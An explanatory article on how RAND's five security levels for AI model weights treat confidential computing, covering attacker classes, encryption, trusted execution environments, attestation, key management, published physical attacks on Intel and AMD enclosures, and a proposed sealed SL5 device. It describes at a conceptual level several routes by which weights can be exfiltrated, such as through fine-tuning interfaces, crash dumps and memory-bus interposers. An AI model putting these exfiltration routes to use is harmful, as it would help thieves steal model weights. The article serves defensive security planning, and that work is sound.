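# Confidential computing in the RAND security levels for AI model weights

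## The RAND security levels and confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed, by running the computation in a sealed-off part of the processor that other programs and the machine's operator cannot read. The RAND security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for how well an AI developer protects its models from theft. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published the scale in May 2024 with suggested measures for each level (RAND, 2024). It first suggests confidential computing at SL4, "when available", and recommends a stricter kind of sealed hardware for SL5.

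### Why stolen weights stay stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. To answer a question, a language model runs it through a long series of multiplications and additions with these numbers, in an order called the architecture. The largest models of 2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On disk, the weights take up several terabytes.

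Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those are 2024 prices. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and knowledge of the architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights.

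A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model weights, and its safeguards, such as monitoring for abuse, run on its own service, which a thief with the file does not need. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research ideas, notes that a stolen training method is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works more or less at once.

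Weights are easier to defend than most of an AI company's other secrets. The file is so large that copying it takes time and produces traffic that a defender can notice or throttle. Few people need to read the weights, since customers want answers and most engineers only want to run the model. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a trillion numbers. So it makes sense to ask whether a developer could keep the weights where only the computation that uses them can read them.

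### The attackers and the levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) was meant to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary for such questions. Five of its six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, which wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic a year later. An interim version of the RAND report came out in 2023.

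The evidence comes mainly from interviews. The methodology chapter lists 32 experts: six national security officials, six people from the information security industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The concluding chapter gives the number as 31, without explaining the difference. Of the 32, 18 were current or former staff of the companies whose security the scale is meant to grade. They know the systems best, but they also have a stake in how demanding the list is.

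The RAND security levels are based on what attackers can do. Nevo and colleagues sort attack operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Head start | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security training, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
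| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access to the target | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
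| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access developed over decades | SL5 |

The names are only illustrations, and the figures are rough upper limits on what an operation in each class can draw on. OC3 is unusual because it includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers. The RAND report groups them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap, so its list for SL3 covers both. OC4 and OC5 differ in priority as much as in ability. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most.

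Each security level is defined by one of these classes. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, and so on up to SL4, which can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The wording is weaker for SL5, a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. According to the 2024 report, nobody could yet build one. The 2026 follow-up reprints these definitions but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 when they apply to weights, because it adds a parallel set for research ideas.

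### Goal and benchmark

Those definitions are goals, so RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures it estimates to be the minimum for a system that meets the goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the SL4 benchmark includes every measure from SL1 to SL3 and adds its own.

A company could install every measure on RAND's SL4 list and still fail to stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop, because somebody left a less secure copy of the weights on another server. Another company could stop those attackers with measures that RAND did not list. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A developer's claim to "meet SL3" is therefore ambiguous until the developer explains whether it can stop the attackers SL3 covers or has installed the listed measures.

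The experts agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basics. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Confidential computing was an exception, with broader support than the level it belongs to. Many experts independently raised it as the next step for protecting weights, and RAND reports overwhelming agreement on this, though it describes the technology as nascent and not ready for production in mid-2024.

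### How a measure gets its level

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of reaching or stealing weights, from unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in. It scores each vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

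A defence against a given attack vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five classes. The first score above 1 is for OC3, so defences against bribery belong at SL3, where RAND first lists an insider threat programme. Planting a spy as a job candidate scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the corresponding defences start at SL4.

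In the whole published table, nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND's text gives the count as eight, and its summary gives it as about a dozen. This small discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single cell.

Nevo and colleagues produced the scores by asking experts for estimates, showing them the tentative results, collecting objections and then holding workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is a judgment about where opinion centred, not an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from traces such as a machine's emissions) and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes.

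The probability is the chance that a single operation, run by the most capable kind of actor in its class, succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 defences. If the attack vector involves defeating a particular defence, the scoring assumes that the target has that defence. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them.

A score of 1 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If an attack works one time in ten, well inside the band for a score of 1, ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall odds, but the placement rule does not account for how many attempts a defender should expect.

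The rule is also only a starting point. The authors then adjusted the lists in rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence in case one fails. They describe this as general engagement with feedback, not a strict formula. Readers therefore can't tell from the score table alone why a particular measure, including confidential computing, ended up at its level.

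### The gap that encryption leaves

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Developers can encrypt weights at rest, on a disk, and in transit, on a network. RAND asks for a best effort at encryption at rest in SL1 and for encryption in transit in SL2. Neither protects the weights while the model runs, because the processor has to multiply the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

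While a model is answering questions, its weights are decrypted in a machine's memory. On an ordinary server, the core of the operating system can read that memory. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Anyone who controls either one, whether a cloud company's administrator or a hacker with the same access, can copy the weights without breaking the encryption.

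Confidential computing closes this gap by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the hardware shields from everything else. The operating system can start and stop a TEE but can't look inside it. The hardware also switches off debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run. The protection has to come from hardware because anyone with full control of the operating system could disable software protections. Intel and AMD build such features into their processors, and Amazon's cloud has its own system, Nitro.

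A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. The larger it is, the more code sits inside the protected area, and a flaw in any of that code could expose the weights.

### Attestation and the release of the key

A protected environment is useful to the owner of the weights only if the owner knows what is running inside it. Attestation lets the owner check this. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the startup process, the operating system and the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. The hardware signs a document containing these hashes with a secret key that only it holds. The owner then compares the hashes with those of the program it approved.

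If the hardware's signing key leaks, an attacker can forge the attestation document. Even a valid attestation shows only which program is running, not that the program is safe. A loader that writes the weights to an open port would pass as long as its fingerprint was on the approved list. For that reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and confirm that they get the identical program, so that nobody can add code unnoticed between the audit and the compiled program.

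The owner can use attestation to control where the weights can be decrypted. The owner keeps the decryption key in a key management system, a service that uses keys on request and restricts their release, and sets a rule that the service may release this key only to a TEE with the right attestation. An operator who copies the encrypted file then can't use it.

The rule then becomes the weak point. If the key service runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can edit the rule and give themselves permission to decrypt without attacking the TEE. RAND's SL4 entry avoids this by calling for a key that the TEE itself generates and keeps.

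### Extending the TEE to an accelerator

Large models run mostly on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that do many multiplications at once. An accelerator is physically separate from the main processor, so the weights have to travel between them, and a TEE on the main processor doesn't automatically protect the weights in transit or on the accelerator.

Some accelerators have their own TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Nvidia's H100 as an example. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it in its private memory and encrypts the results before they leave. In one version of this design, only the accelerator gets the key, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so both chips need protection.

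If the accelerator has no such features, the system can reserve it for the TEE on the main processor, so that no other program on the machine can reach it. The paper calls this "not airtight" because the weights cross the connection between the chips unencrypted. It also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between accelerators, a significant omission for the biggest models, which don't fit on one chip.

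### From encrypted file to answered question

Here is how one model would pass through a system of this kind, with a TEE on each chip and the key in an outside key service:

1. The developer finishes training and encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service, and puts the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage.
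2. The developer and the cloud provider audit a small loader program, which contains no secrets and would work for many different models. The developer enters the program's fingerprint in the key service's rule.
3. The provider's machine starts the loader in a TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The provider's own software handles this step and sees only scrambled data.
4. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation document that contains the public key.
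5. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint, recovers the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Only the private key inside the TEE can open the reply.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted channel to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.
7. A user's software checks the TEE's attestation, encrypts a question with a public key from that document and sends it. The TEE decrypts the question, the model computes an answer, and the answer goes back encrypted.

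In a simpler variant of the last step, the provider decrypts the question on arrival and forwards it to the TEE. The provider can then read users' questions but not the weights. A system can protect the users, the model, or both.

This sequence begins after training. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines, a readable copy of the weights existed there before step 1, and a thief would do better to steal that copy than to attack the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see two ways to deal with this. The developer can harden the training machines and destroy the readable copy once the encrypted one exists, or it can train the model inside a TEE, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights.

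## What RAND asks for from SL1 to SL4

RAND asks developers to encrypt weights on disks and networks from the lowest levels of its scale, but it doesn't ask for protection against the machine that is running the model until SL4. Each level adds the following to the one before:

| Level | On a disk | On a network | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Best-effort encryption, at least 128-bit | The same encryption on untrusted networks, such as the internet | Access control and a log of who opened the weights |
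| SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption, keys in a key management system, weights on servers only | No readable weights on public or unencrypted channels | Hardware login keys for staff, logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Nothing new | Staff reach the weights only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Physically separate setups, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Nothing new | Confidential computing "when available", and interface hardware that can't run arbitrary code |

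### Encryption and keys at SL1 and SL2

At SL1 the developer keeps most copies of the weights with an ordinary cloud provider and relies on that provider's guards. RAND trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices, so a researcher may still have the weights on a work laptop.

SL2 doubles the length of the encryption key, but this probably matters less than the other changes at that level. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The typical SL2 attacker will look for the key in a script, a configuration file or an engineer's email rather than attack the encryption.

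At SL2, RAND asks developers to keep all keys in a key management system, so that nobody leaves one in readable form, and to make users authenticate before a key will decrypt anything. Weights stay on servers with built-in access control, and nobody may copy them to an ordinary file system. Because researchers make extra copies for convenience, a developer must either block unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them. The network rule also becomes stricter, covering any unencrypted channel, including one inside the company.

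At SL2, the whole relevant development team still has access to the weights. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at this level, but the SL2 measures do not address that risk.

### Restricted interfaces at SL3

SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats. RAND's main measure against them is to bar even authorised staff from reading any copy of the weights directly. Staff can instead call functions that the security team has reviewed, run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in an isolated room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

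The reviewed functions show how hard it is to let people use the weights without letting them take them. For ordinary use, a function accepts text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), RAND suggests a pair of functions, neither of which returns a weight. One runs the model forwards and returns the results of its last layer. The other takes gradients, the numbers that show how the output should change, and passes them backwards through the model.

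A function can leak the weights without copying the file. If it returns one weight at a time, an employee can call it until they have every weight. An engineer who can choose the formula that scores the model's output and read the score can also extract the weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and studying a model's internals, fail the SL3 rules because they give full access.

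RAND also limits how many people may use the more flexible routes. It allows 100 people to run their own code with capped output, 50 to work in the isolated room, and 20 to make copies. Experts disagreed strongly about such numbers, and some wanted access cut to the low tens.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). He imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent sure that any given employee won't leak the weights. If 50 such employees can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. The example shows why RAND prefers changing what people can do with the weights to finding more trustworthy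 people.

The interfaces restrict only the people who use them. A hacker who controls the server's operating system can still read the decrypted weights from memory. In RAND's summary of measures, the SL3 entry for "Security During Transport and Use" is blank.

SL3 calls for measures that make a break-in less likely but don't keep the weights from an intruder who succeeds. The machines that hold the weights may not run less secure applications or serve other organisations. The code that touches the weights must be as small as possible, and the security team must frequently compare it with a protected reference copy. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence.

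This weakness complicates cloud hosting at SL3. RAND bars third-party services from accessing the weights, but it lets developers keep them with a cloud provider on a network reserved for sensitive data. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider could still read the memory, so the developer has to rely on the provider's promises and procedures.

### The setting at SL4

At SL4, RAND wants the most critical protections built into hardware, even if this means changing how data centres are set up. It no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for these protections.

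Confidential computing is one of several protections RAND asks for. The weights are kept only in physically isolated setups, each of which may be a single machine or a whole data centre. The developer removes cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and blocks their USB ports, sometimes with glue. Requests from outside pass through simple specialised chips that can't run arbitrary code. Changes to the interface software are released at least 24 hours after they are proposed, so that an attacker who hijacks several employees' accounts can't push through a malicious change overnight.

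These requirements limit what confidential computing can do for a developer that rents its machines. People often buy the technology to run sensitive work on someone else's computer. But RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the SL4 isolation rules, and it treats any cloud arrangement as insufficient unless the developer's hardware has at least its own room. A developer that runs its model in a TEE on a rack shared with other customers would satisfy at best one SL4 entry.

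### Three conditions for the TEE

RAND points out that confidential computing can serve several purposes. A system might use it to hide users' questions from the operator, for example, and do nothing for the weights. The SL4 entry therefore has three conditions:

1. The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights is one that the TEE generated, and only the TEE stores it.
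3. The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

A developer could meet any two of these and still lose the weights.

**Physical protection.** Suppose a developer handles the key and the code correctly but uses a processor whose TEE protects only against hostile software. A bribed technician opens the machine, attaches a device to the connection between the processor and its memory, and recovers secrets from the traffic. The developer's checks still pass because the approved program is running. If the stolen secrets include the key that signs attestation documents, the damage spreads to other machines.

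RAND's rule on layered defence suggests that this condition is still necessary at SL4, despite the guards and locked rooms. SL4 calls for four independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. Testers examine each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the system's security. A developer that treats the TEE as one of its four layers therefore can't rely on guards to make up for a physical weakness in it.

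For SL4, RAND says only that the TEE should include protections against physical attacks, without specifying how much protection is enough. For the SL5 device, it specifies a state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure and cites a federal standard for it. A chassis that shuts down when someone opens it might meet the SL4 condition, although it would do little to stop an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory.

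If the developer keeps the encryption key in an outside key service, the system would fail RAND's condition even if the hardware resists tampering and every machine that runs the model is genuine. The service also has the key, and an intruder could take it from there.

RAND's version removes that target but is harder to operate. If a key exists in only one TEE, only that machine can decrypt the matching copy of the weights, so a developer with 1,000 such machines would need 1,000 keys and 1,000 separately encrypted copies. The system that produced those copies would need access to readable weights, so it would have to be as secure as the TEEs. If a machine broke, its key would be lost, and the developer would have to prepare a new copy for the replacement.

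Alternatively, TEEs could check each other's attestation and pass a shared key between them, so that no person or ordinary server ever holds it. Whether this meets RAND's requirement depends on whether "the TEE" means one device or a group of devices that trust each other, and the SL4 entry doesn't specify which.

A third developer keeps the key inside tamper-resistant hardware. The TEE accepts any program the developer has signed, and the developer's build system signs whatever engineers submit. An engineer adds a diagnostic feature that saves the contents of memory after a crash. The next time the program crashes, it writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The signature was valid, but nobody had audited the program for ways the weights could get out.

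Old versions cause a similar problem. If auditors find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the faulty version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could load it unless the TEE also checks that the program is on a current list. This is why it matters that RAND asks for code that is prespecified as well as signed.

Auditing the code may be the most laborious part. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software used to train models and monitor training runs has "enormous sprawling dependencies", meaning it relies on a great many other packages. The documentation for some of this software warns against using it in secure environments. RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review, and that a developer would need to put a very large effort into securing them or building its own. Running an unmodified platform inside a TEE would put all of those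 packages inside it too, where the TEE would not protect the weights from them.

The condition on code also narrows what the SL4 entry covers. RAND considered five settings where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services, and copies that run at another organisation's site. A program that only runs the model and returns its response can handle the last three, but it can't train a model and would hinder most research on one. RAND's SL4 entry on interface hardware allows for training and fine-tuning where necessary, but the entry on confidential computing mentions neither. Taken literally, the wording means that training at SL4 depends on isolation and restricted interfaces.

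The conditions matter most when the model runs at another organisation's site, because that organisation has the machine and plenty of time to open the case, and the developer's guards are not there.

### What "when available" means

RAND's table of SL4 measures lists confidential computing with the qualifier "when available", and no other entry has a similar qualifier. RAND included it because the technology was still immature on graphics processors (GPUs).

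The phrase has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean that the measure applies once a developer can buy any accelerator with a TEE, in which case it applied almost immediately, since Nvidia's H100 already had the feature when RAND published the report. Or it could mean that the measure applies once hardware meets the three conditions, in which case it did not apply in 2024, because RAND says in the same entry that existing GPU implementations had no protection against physical attacks.

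The second reading fits RAND's explanation better, since it would be odd to set conditions and then accept hardware known to fail one of them. But under that reading, a developer could leave out confidential computing and still claim to have every available SL4 measure. RAND gives no date and names nobody to decide when the hardware is good enough, so the developer, who would have to pay for it, makes that judgment.

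At SL4, RAND also asks the developer to audit the source code of all hardware used on its devices and confirm that it is secure. RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". Nevo said in the interview that GPU firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, usually goes unaudited. A TEE on a GPU depends on that firmware, so an accelerator could meet all three conditions for confidential computing and still fall short of SL4.

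### Why the experts agreed

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the "shocking consensus" about confidential computing surprised his team. RAND doesn't explain the consensus, but its account of the experts' disagreements suggests a possible reason. They disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Much of the burden of confidential computing falls on chipmakers, who have to build the hardware, and on infrastructure engineers, who have to make the model run on it. Nevo expected the running costs to be "pretty minor" once the infrastructure existed. A researcher who already works through a restricted interface might not notice the change. By contrast, cutting the number of people with access, or forcing them to work in a sealed room, affects how everyone does their job. This may explain why even people who doubted the need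 for SL4 measures could support confidential computing.

The experts agreed that a correct implementation would be a major improvement, but this was a forecast, because they had no record of the technology's use on the largest models. A correct implementation would have to meet all three conditions.

Nevo did not think confidential computing was sufficient against some attackers, though he said some enthusiasts treat it as a silver bullet. He noted that it does not protect against the people who set up the system and sign the code, or against tampering with the hardware before it reaches the developer. He still called it one of the most important things the industry should be doing. He urged Nvidia and other hardware companies to improve their support for it and AI companies to prioritize deploying it.

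### An urgent priority at the fourth level

RAND's placement of confidential computing at SL4 seems at odds with its advice on what developers should do first. The summary of RAND (2024) lists eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies, with confidential computing listed last. The others include keeping the weights in fewer places, reducing the number of people with access, hardening interfaces and setting up insider threat programmes, which belong to SL2 and SL3. Confidential computing is the only one of the eight that first appears in the benchmarks at SL4.

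RAND says that "most" of the eight measures are feasible within about a year if companies give them priority, but it singles out confidential computing as more challenging than the rest. RAND therefore does not promise that a developer could have confidential computing working within a year.

The security levels describe which attackers a developer should expect to stop once all of a level's measures are in place, while RAND's list of priorities covers what to start on now. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but says developers that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on the measures that take longest. Confidential computing is one of these measures because it depends on new hardware and rewritten software.

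The levels don't follow the schedule closely. RAND's summary also names efforts that might take about five years, including the SL5 device and physical limits on bandwidth, though the benchmarks include those limits at SL4. Two SL4 measures for weights therefore have different timetables.

Some of the tension remains, because the summary lists adopting confidential computing as an urgent priority for companies without the qualifier "when available". A reader would have to reach the chapter on security levels to learn that the technology was not production-ready, and the appendix to learn that GPU versions lacked physical protection. An executive who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that the company should buy the feature and switch it on. A more cautious conclusion is that a developer should start designing for it and keep all its other defences in the meantime.

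### The hardware since 2024

In his August 2024 interview, Nevo said the H100 was the only GPU that supported confidential computing. He said its threat model, the list of attacks its maker designed it to resist, included no physical attacks. The H100 therefore fails RAND's physical condition.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, were on sale in 2025 and 2026. They extend the protection to the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one chip. Encrypting these links also makes it harder to steal data by tapping them. Blackwell improves on the H100, but it is still far from a device built to withstand an attacker with tools and time.

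Physical attacks that university researchers published in autumn 2025 suggest that this gap matters in practice. The attacks target TEEs on main processors from Intel and AMD, and each requires the attacker to place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules. The board used in one attack, Battering RAM, costs about $50. It behaves normally while the machine starts up and passes its checks, then redirects protected memory to places the attacker can reach.

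Another attack, TEE.fail, works on newer memory and needs less than $1,000 of equipment. It exploits a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. By recording the traffic and looking for repeats, the researchers recovered secret keys, including keys used to sign attestation documents. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their TEEs are designed to stop.

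These attacks do not read an accelerator's memory directly. In chips such as the H100, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for an attacker's board. But an accelerator's TEE usually works with one on the main processor. If the main processor decrypts the weights and passes them on, as in one of the designs by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, breaking its TEE exposes the weights. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use the weakness to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. If only the accelerator held the key, there would be less to steal from the main processor, but the developer would still need a reliable way to identify the accelerator.

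The attackers SL4 covers could easily afford the parts, which even an amateur's budget on RAND's scale would cover. Reaching the machine and working on it unnoticed is harder, because SL4's guards, logs and separate rooms are there to prevent it. The attacks would therefore be difficult to carry out in a well-run SL4 facility. They would still show that the TEE is not an independent layer, because it works only while physical security keeps attackers away from the machine.

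The other two conditions depend more on the developer than on the chip. A TEE on a current processor can generate its own key, and attestation can show which program is running, but the hardware doesn't force a developer to use those features as RAND asks. Newer accelerators won't fix a key service with a careless administrator or a program that nobody has audited. A developer can't meet the physical condition through software, and the published attacks give little reason to think that the TEEs on sale in 2025 met it.

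### The 2026 report on research ideas

In July 2026, RAND published its report on algorithmic insights, the research ideas and techniques behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their new levels as an extension of the weight levels. Under the new levels, a developer that wants to protect its insights should first meet an appropriate weight level and then add further measures. Confidential computing therefore remains at SL4 in the scheme for weights, with the same qualifier as in 2024, when RAND judged the hardware unready.

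Confidential computing does less to protect the insights. Researchers have to read, discuss and change these ideas to use them, so the ideas can't be kept inside a processor, and an attacker may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore organise their levels around compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it.

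Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to the weights can learn some of the techniques used to make them, so keeping the weights secret also protects part of a developer's research. They still allow a developer to choose different levels for its weights and its research insights. For example, a company might pursue the fourth level for its weights and stay at the second for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

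## Sealed hardware at SL5: RAND's design and the 2026 SL5 standard

RAND's summary table for SL5 has no entry for confidential computing, because the SL4 entry carries over. For storing the weights, the table lists only "extreme isolation" on a network cut off from the outside world. The appendix and the notes under the table add an alternative, a sealed device that keeps the weights inside permanently.

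### An isolated network or a sealed device

At SL5, every copy of the weights must be in one of two places, one of which is a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything before it leaves this network, including printed pages and USB sticks, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. Staff must encrypt outgoing data and put it on easily destroyed media, such as optical discs. Each disc may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 GB may leave per month across all routes.

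For a model with 1 TB of weights, each disc could hold at most 10 GB, and a thief who secretly used the whole allowance would need 20 months to remove the full file. But RAND's advice on output limits is to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, because a thief could store each weight in four bits and still get decent performance, or take only part of the model. The thief would then need only 100 GB, which would take two months. For a 5 TB model, it would take ten months.

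The SL5 cap is 50 GB a month for a model of any size, whereas SL4 has an output limit that scales with the model. The SL4 limit applies to continuous connections such as network cables, and RAND suggests setting it at around 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. The SL5 cap allows 600 GB a year, which is 5 percent of a 12 TB model, so it is looser than the SL4 limit for anything smaller. Because a developer at SL5 still has to meet the SL4 limit, the 50 GB cap matters mostly for discs, paper and other things that people carry out.

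The other permitted place is a hardware security module (HSM) built for machine learning. An ordinary HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a cryptographic key on request without revealing it. RAND bases its proposal on how root certificate authorities, the organisations that ultimately vouch for the identity of websites, protect their private keys. They send a document into the device and get a signature back. With a language model, a question would go in and an answer would come out, while the weights stayed inside.

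Weights are much harder to seal in hardware than an encryption key. A typical key takes up 32 bytes, and 1 TB of weights is about 30 billion times larger. The device would also have to run the model, so the accelerators would need to sit inside the sealed part. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it would take at least 13 of them to hold 1 TB. RAND did not know of any existing device of this kind.

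### From the SL4 TEE to the SL5 device

| | TEE at SL4 | Sealed device at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| What stays inside | The key that decrypts the weights | The weights themselves |
| What keeps the weights in | Audited, signed code | Limits built into the hardware, as well as signed code |
| Physical protection | Some, of unspecified strength | A state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure |
| Permitted work | Running the model | Running the model and limited fine-tuning |
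| Assurance of the hardware | Audit of its source code | Formal verification of the critical components |

With an SL4 TEE, the encrypted weights can sit on an ordinary disk, so a thief could copy the file and decrypt it years later if a flaw in the chip exposes the key. The SL5 device prevents this because there is no file to copy, even an encrypted one.

If a device breaks, its copy of the weights is lost, just as a key held in a single TEE is lost if that TEE fails. SL5 also forbids any backup system for recovering keys, so a developer that loses a key permanently loses the data.

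A hardware limit would hold even if a badly audited program got a valid signature, because the device would have no function that returns the weights. RAND also asks for formal verification of the critical hardware at SL5, meaning a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such a proof is more realistic for a device with two functions than for a general-purpose chip.

Even a device that only answers questions reveals some information about its weights. RAND's test is that nobody should be able to extract the weights with the number of requests expected over the device's normal lifetime. For example, a device that produces 1,000 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 100,000 could output up to about 65 GB of information a year, since each token carries at most about 17 bits. No known attack comes close to that limit through ordinary answers. But over several years the limit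 exceeds the 100 GB that a compressed 1 TB model might need, so the designers can't rule out extraction from file size alone.

Fine-tuning is riskier because an engineer who can choose any loss function (the scoring formula) could extract weights, as at SL3. RAND therefore wants the device to restrict the loss function and other settings in hardware.

### A security level that does not exist

RAND says that the enclosure should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2019, is the US government's standard for devices that perform encryption. It has only four security levels, and Level 4 is the strictest, so no enclosure can be built or certified to Level 6.

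RAND most likely meant Level 4, since it asks for a state-of-the-art enclosure and is unlikely to have chosen a middle level. Level 4 requires a device to detect attempts to get in from any side and erase its secrets. But this is a guess, and the June 2024 revision did not correct the error. A developer writing the requirement into a purchase contract would have to decide for itself what RAND meant.

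The mistake matters less because RAND treats the standard as a minimum. It warns that conforming may not be enough and recommends specialised guidance from national security agencies. Those agencies know more about how well enclosures hold up against state laboratories, but their advice may not be public, which would make it hard for outsiders to check whether a device meets the SL5 requirement.

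### Why production needs the device

RAND expects developers to train models and do at least some of their research on the isolated network, including any research that needs direct access to the weights. It expects models in production to run only on sealed devices, whether they serve the public, the developer's own staff or another organisation with a copy on its premises.

An isolated network can't serve customers, because several people would have to approve each answer before it left the network. Production systems need a live connection, which gives an attacker a way in. If the weights are in a sealed device, an intruder who took over every surrounding server could query the model but not read its weights.

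RAND considers the sealed device far more robust than any other approach in its report. Nobody, alone or in a group, could reach the weights except through a few fixed functions. The device would also depend less on staff following policies and configuring servers correctly, and lapses in these cause many ordinary security failures. People could still abuse the functions it offers.

If the device can't handle the initial training, the developer would train the model on the isolated network and load the weights into the device there. The sealed device would be the only storage allowed to carry weights out of the network. This would remove the step between training and use in which the weights are exposed.

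RAND allows the isolated network to have external connections for production-critical uses. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the network as "completely isolated" and its expectation that production will run on sealed devices elsewhere. Perhaps the exception covers a period before the devices exist, but RAND doesn't say so.

### What RAND left open

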